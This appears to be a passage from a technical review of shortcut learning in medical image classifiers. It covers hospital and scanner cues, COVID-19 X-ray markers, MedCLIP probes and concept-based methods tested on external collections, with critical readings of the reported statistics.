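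When a shortcut is known and the training set contains exceptions, weighting the groups is a strong baseline that takes little extra work. On Müller and Berens's X-rays, balancing worked well even though only 5% of the images were exceptions. The confounded datasets in the KnoBo study had no exceptions because the researchers had removed them. The original collections recorded each patient's sex and age, so a developer could have balanced the data. KnoBo has a clearer advantage when nobody has identified the shortcut, because neither its concept labels nor its training uses information about one.

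A direct test could compare weighted logistic regression, SpurCon, a reliance penalty and KnoBo's detectors on the same frozen network, first with 2% conflicting images and then with none. The concept-based methods should have their largest advantage in the second case, where group weights can't help and SpurCon's most important pairs don't exist.

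## Medical images from other hospitals

Researchers don't know in advance which shortcuts an ordinary collection of hospital images contains, as they do when they plant a marker themselves. Several may be present, and they can change at a new hospital along with the scanners, the patients and the way doctors diagnose. The evidence comes from audits of what trained classifiers rely on and from a few external tests of concept-based classifiers.

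### Recognising the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but in 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of those from Indiana. They also trained a neural network to identify the hospital each image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images.

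The hospital alone is a strong predictor of pneumonia. If every Mount Sinai image gets the score 1 and every NIH image the score 0, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\tfrac12\,(1+p_1-p_0)$$

where $p_1$ is Mount Sinai's share of the images with pneumonia and $p_0$ its share of the images without. These shares are 91% and 20%, which gives about 86%. Zech and colleagues measured 86.1% on their test images.

A pneumonia classifier trained on images from Mount Sinai and NIH scored 93.1% on new images from the two hospitals combined, but only 80.5% on Mount Sinai images alone and 73.3% on NIH images alone. Much of the combined score therefore came from ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients. The classifier scored 81.5% on images from Indiana, no worse than on images from either training hospital alone, although the Indiana data contain only 39 cases of pneumonia. The drop from 93.1% to 81.5% reflects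 the inflated combined score more than a failure in Indiana.

Zech and colleagues then built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When one hospital had about ten times the other's rate, the networks did better on new images from the same two hospitals but no better on images from Indiana.

### COVID-19 X-rays

Researchers trained many early COVID-19 classifiers on positive images from one source and negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, copied this design with 408 positive X-rays, mostly from figures in publications and from websites, and negative X-rays from the NIH. On images from a region of Spain, the networks lost half of their predictive performance. The same performance gap appeared with simpler networks and in a test that counted an image as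 positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

Attribution maps often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of an X-ray. DeGrave and colleagues therefore swapped these markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker swap did, and only four raised the negative image's score as much.

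An audit can also examine the dataset instead of the classifier. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tests whether networks that each detect one kind of shortcut can separate positive from negative images. The networks could do this using sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, which computer scientists assembled, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three may still contain other kinds of shortcuts.

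### Traces of the camera

Some differences between sources are invisible to people. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) report that standard image networks encode how a photograph was compressed and which make of camera took it. To find out why, they assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each class in the ImageNet training set. They then recompressed a chosen share of the photographs with their class's setting and the rest with a random one.

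As this share grew, the networks relied more on compression, and when it was high, they recognised unaltered photographs less well. They also became better at identifying the make of camera, which the researchers had not manipulated. When class and compression were not linked, a linear classifier could barely recover the JPEG setting from the activations. Training on blurred, recoloured and grey versions of the photographs made the networks less sensitive to both compression and camera.

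The experiments used no medical images, but a scanner that took most of the images of sick patients could introduce the same kind of cue. There is no obvious way to address it with concept-based guidance, because a doctor can't name or check a pattern that nobody sees. A reliance penalty might still work for compression, since developers can make example pairs by saving the same scan at two compression settings. For scanners, they would need comparable images of the same patients from two machines.

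### MedCLIP

In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) looked for drain and scanner shortcuts in MedCLIP, a vision-language model for medical images. They froze its image network, attached 17 linear classifiers at successive depths and trained each to detect a disease. They call these classifiers probes, but unlike the probes described earlier, these predict the disease rather than the shortcut.

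On NIH X-rays, the last classifier detected pneumothorax with an AUROC of 84.0% among patients with a chest drain and 81.2% among those without. The study cites a much larger gap for an older network, 94% against 77%. However, the small gap does not rule out that MedCLIP relies on drains. The image counts suggest that the researchers compared patients who had the same drain status. If so, a drain could raise every patient's score by the same amount without changing either AUROC. The drain labels for healthy patients came from another network and were unreliable, missing a visible drain in three of the five images that the researchers inspected.

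The main evidence is how the classifiers' confidence changes with depth. On the NIH images, confidence stayed low until the 13th of 16 blocks and then rose, mostly for patients with pneumothorax. In earlier experiments with planted artefacts, confidence rose late for small, local shortcuts and earlier for noise across the whole image. The late rise on the NIH images is consistent with the classifiers using chest drains as a shortcut, but also with them detecting the collapsed lung itself, because its edge is a local sign too.

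The scanner figures from PadChest, a Spanish collection, are more informative. Of the 82 test images with pneumothorax, 78 came from Philips machines, while the images without it were split almost evenly between Philips and a second manufacturer. The AUROC was 80.1% within the Philips images, 85.2% within the others and 87.5% overall. The overall figure can exceed both only if the classifier does especially well when comparing images from different manufacturers. The counts imply that it ranked a Philips image with pneumothorax above the other manufacturer's image without it in at least 94% of such pairs. A scanner shortcut would explain this, as hospital identity did for Zech and colleagues, but so would healthier patients being scanned on the other manufacturer's machines. The figures are also uncertain because there are so few positive images.

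### What an audit can prove

A swap test with a control, such as exchanging markers between images, is the most direct way to test whether a classifier relies on a feature, at least for the images tested. Changing only a correlation in the training set, as Zech and colleagues and Stojnić and colleagues did, shows that the correlation causes the classifier to rely on the feature. Differences between subgroups are weaker evidence because the patients may also differ in age or disease severity.

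An audit usually can't measure what share of the errors at a new hospital comes from shortcuts, or therefore how much a corrective method could reduce those errors. It also can't prove that a classifier uses no shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam about as well at new hospitals as at the old ones, so an external test could miss a shortcut based on either.

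### LCRReg on five other collections

Corbetta and colleagues tested whether pulling a network toward a medical concept helps on images from elsewhere. They again trained networks to detect diabetic retinopathy on APTOS, this time without planted markers, and tested them on five other collections of retinal photographs. With two classes, guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%. The table shows the average balanced accuracy in per cent over five runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

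| Test images | Ordinary training | LCRReg | Hybrid post-hoc CBM | Hybrid with LCRReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APTOS | 96.8 (2.1) | 94.7 (2.4) | 96.4 (1.8) | 95.2 (3.1) |
| RLDR | 52.1 (1.8) | 51.8 (1.4) | 54.1 (2.1) | 54.6 (2.3) |
| IDRiD | 68.7 (6.5) | 69.5 (3.5) | 69.0 (6.0) | 71.9 (8.8) |
| DeepDR | 55.8 (2.6) | 58.3 (2.5) | 62.3 (3.7) | 62.9 (4.1) |
| DDR | 57.2 (4.0) | 59.7 (1.8) | 60.4 (3.8) | 61.8 (2.9) |
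| EyePACS | 52.1 (0.01) | 52.3 (5.2) | 53.1 (0.01) | 54.8 (1.7) |
| Average of the five external sets | 57.2 | 58.3 | 59.8 | 61.2 |

LCRReg raised the ordinary network's average accuracy on the external collections by 1.1 points and the hybrid's by 1.4 points. The ordinary network is 39.6 points less accurate on those collections than on APTOS. LCRReg narrows this gap to 36.4 points, but about two thirds of the narrowing comes from lower accuracy on APTOS. Even the best combination is only 11 points better than guessing on the external collections, compared with 45 points on APTOS.

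Corbetta and colleagues call the gains modest but statistically significant, with $p=0.0058$ in a Wilcoxon test. The ten pairs of averages in the table, five for each kind of model, reproduce this value: LCRReg was better in nine pairs and slightly worse in one, which gives $p=6/1024\approx0.0059$. If the researchers ran the test this way, they treated the ten pairs as independent, although the same few trained networks probably produced all of them. Tested separately, the five pairs without the hybrid give $p=0.19$ and the five with it give $p=0.06$.

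Results also vary widely between runs. For LCRReg alone, none of the five differences reaches twice its standard error. The two standard deviations of 0.01 on EyePACS are implausibly small and may be fractions rather than percentage points.

The hybrid model gained 2.6 points over the ordinary network without LCRReg, more than twice LCRReg's own gain. It is unclear how much of this gain comes from concepts, because the hybrid's residual predictor uses all the activations. As on Elements, there was no control with random concept vectors.

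A drop of 40 points is unusually large. The review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* covers six studies of other scans and tasks, most of which report small losses. In one, the balanced accuracy of a bone metastasis classifier fell from 86.8% to 83.4%. Part of the loss on retinal images may come from the decision threshold. For example, a new camera might raise every image's score, so that healthy eyes score between 0.6 and 0.7 and diseased eyes between 0.7 and 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, the network would call every eye diseased and its balanced accuracy would be 50%, even though it still ranks every diseased eye above every healthy one. A few local images would be enough to correct the threshold. The external results don't include AUROC, which would reveal such a case.

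### Other external tests

In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025) tested a mammogram classifier named IAIA-BL. It first scores the margin of a mass as smooth, indistinct or spiky, then predicts cancer from those scores. Its developers had trained it at Duke University, with 15 images in which a radiologist had outlined the relevant details. The external images came from Emory University and iCAD, a company that sells detection software.

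The AUROC for the margin fell from 95% at Duke to 63% at Emory and 70% at iCAD. An ordinary network trained on the same images did slightly better, with 68% at Emory and 72% at iCAD. For cancer, the models lost an average of 12 points, though the sites' confidence intervals overlapped.

IAIA-BL's strongest activation nevertheless stayed mostly inside the marked region, with 94% of it there at Duke, 100% at Emory and 92% at iCAD. For the ordinary network, the share inside the region, measured with one kind of attribution map, fell from 64% at Duke to 16% at iCAD. Activating in the right region was therefore not enough for IAIA-BL to classify the mass's margin correctly. Differences in labelling may be one reason, since a single radiologist labelled the margins in the training set, while each external site supplied its own labels.

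*Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested concept bottleneck models on images of skin and white blood cells. Some versions also learned which concepts clinicians consider relevant to each class. The table gives their accuracy.

| Bottleneck model | Skin, own source | Skin, external | Cells, own source | Cells, external (Scirep) | Cells, external (Raabin) |
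|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 75.3% | 65.7% | 99.7% | 84.1% | 75.1% |
| VGG16 with clinical knowledge | 77.0% | 62.1% | 99.8% | 84.0% | 77.2% |
| ResNet34 | 77.7% | 62.9% | 99.8% | 80.3% | 37.4% |
| ResNet34 with clinical knowledge | 77.4% | 62.3% | 99.7% | 83.0% | 16.7% |

Clinical knowledge raised external accuracy in two of six comparisons and lowered it in four. A concept can also look different in images from another source. Cell cytoplasm, for example, is mostly blue in the training images but pink in the Raabin collection, because laboratories stain their samples differently. He et al. therefore use a few labelled images from the new source to find concepts whose scores have become unstable, then switch them off or double them. With four images per class, this raised ResNet34's accuracy on Raabin from 37.4% to 55.0% and left its accuracy on the original source unchanged. Fine-tuning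 on the same images raised accuracy on Raabin to 75.7% but lowered it on the original source to 63.0%. The study includes no ordinary network for comparison, so it can't show whether the bottleneck helped or harmed.

Few results exist for other designs. *Dual-Scale Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Network for Explainable 3D Lung Nodule Malignancy Classification* cites earlier work in which networks that predict radiological signs along with malignancy reached an AUROC of 99.2% on the standard collection and 92.3% on an independent one. *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (Harmanani, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports an "external validation" of its breast cancer model, but this consists of training and testing the method on the CUB bird photographs.

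All of these tests used existing images. Researchers do not appear to have tested a concept-based medical image classifier prospectively, by fixing the model first and then tracking its performance on new patients.

Large pre-trained networks make even retrospective tests harder to arrange, because the test images may have been in the pre-training data. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026), an audit of tuberculosis screening, rules out one model's result as independent evidence for this reason. For other models in the audit, the records are too incomplete to tell whether the results are independent.

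### Demographic shortcuts at new hospitals

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies shortcuts based on age, race and sex. The team is different from the one behind KnoBo, and its methods use no concepts. The team trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, using ordinary training and five alternatives, and tested them on five other collections. Their main measure was the fairness gap, the difference between patient groups in the rate of the more harmful error, which for most tasks is missing a disease.

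On new images from Boston, models with ordinary training missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those over 80. Group DRO and adversarial training could close this gap with little loss in AUROC.

As in the 2023 study by Yang et al., the improvement did not reliably carry over. Yang and colleagues examined 16 combinations of task and patient characteristic. In five of them, networks with a smaller fairness gap in Boston tended to have a larger gap elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was positive but weak. But networks with a high overall AUROC in Boston also tended to have a high one elsewhere. One network trained in California had no gap between the sexes there, but in Boston its rate of wrongly declaring sick patients healthy was 3.2 percentage points higher for women than for men. That rate had risen for both sexes,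 but much more for women.

The networks whose activations contained the least information about the patient's age, race or sex had smaller gaps at new hospitals than the networks that had looked fairest in Boston. Adversarial training, which removes this information, also did best among the methods. Probes may therefore be more useful for choosing a network than its performance in Boston suggests. The reported $p$-values, as low as $10^{-117}$, exaggerate the certainty. They are too small to come from the 42 settings in the comparison, and the calculation probably counted 1,000 resamplings of those settings as separate observations.

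Larger models also have this problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a leading chest X-ray model missed disease more often in female, younger and Black patients across five public collections.

These results concern fairness, and the gap can shrink without accuracy improving. Yang and colleagues also note that sex or age can be a real cause of disease, in which case a classifier that ignores it loses useful information.

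### Why gains shrink

Part of the reason is that a reversed test set contains only conflicting images, while at a new hospital the shortcut may still predict the correct label for many patients. Suppose a method raises accuracy on conflicting images by 20 points and lowers it on aligned ones by 2. If $q$ is the share of aligned images, the overall gain is $20(1-q)-2q$ points.

| Aligned images in the test set | Gain |
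|---|---|
| 0% | 20 points |
| 50% | 9 points |
| 80% | 2.4 points |
| 90% | 0.2 points |

The same correction can therefore appear to help a lot on images with reversed markers but very little on images from another hospital. Real collections may also contain several shortcuts, so correcting one may only lead the network to rely on another.

Differences in scanners, patients and diagnostic criteria can also lower external accuracy, even when a model uses no shortcut. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) compares a model's internal performance with its performance on external patients who resemble those in the training data, to separate out the effect of patient differences. The usual comparison showed a gap at four hospitals. After matching, the gap remained more pronounced at only one, so patient differences seem to explain much of it at the other three. Concept-based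 guidance can't remove a gap caused by patient differences.

Medical concepts are also hard to isolate, so Corbetta and colleagues pasted microaneurysms into healthy images. A linear classifier separated these examples about equally well in networks trained on APTOS and in networks trained on the collection that supplied the lesions. The researchers take this as a sign that the concept is robust to a change of source. But both tests used the same example images, so the result does not show that the concept vector responds to microaneurysms in photographs from a third hospital.

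The concept list was short too, containing only microaneurysms. More advanced disease also causes larger bleeds and deposits, and LCRReg may have suppressed these signs along with any shortcuts.
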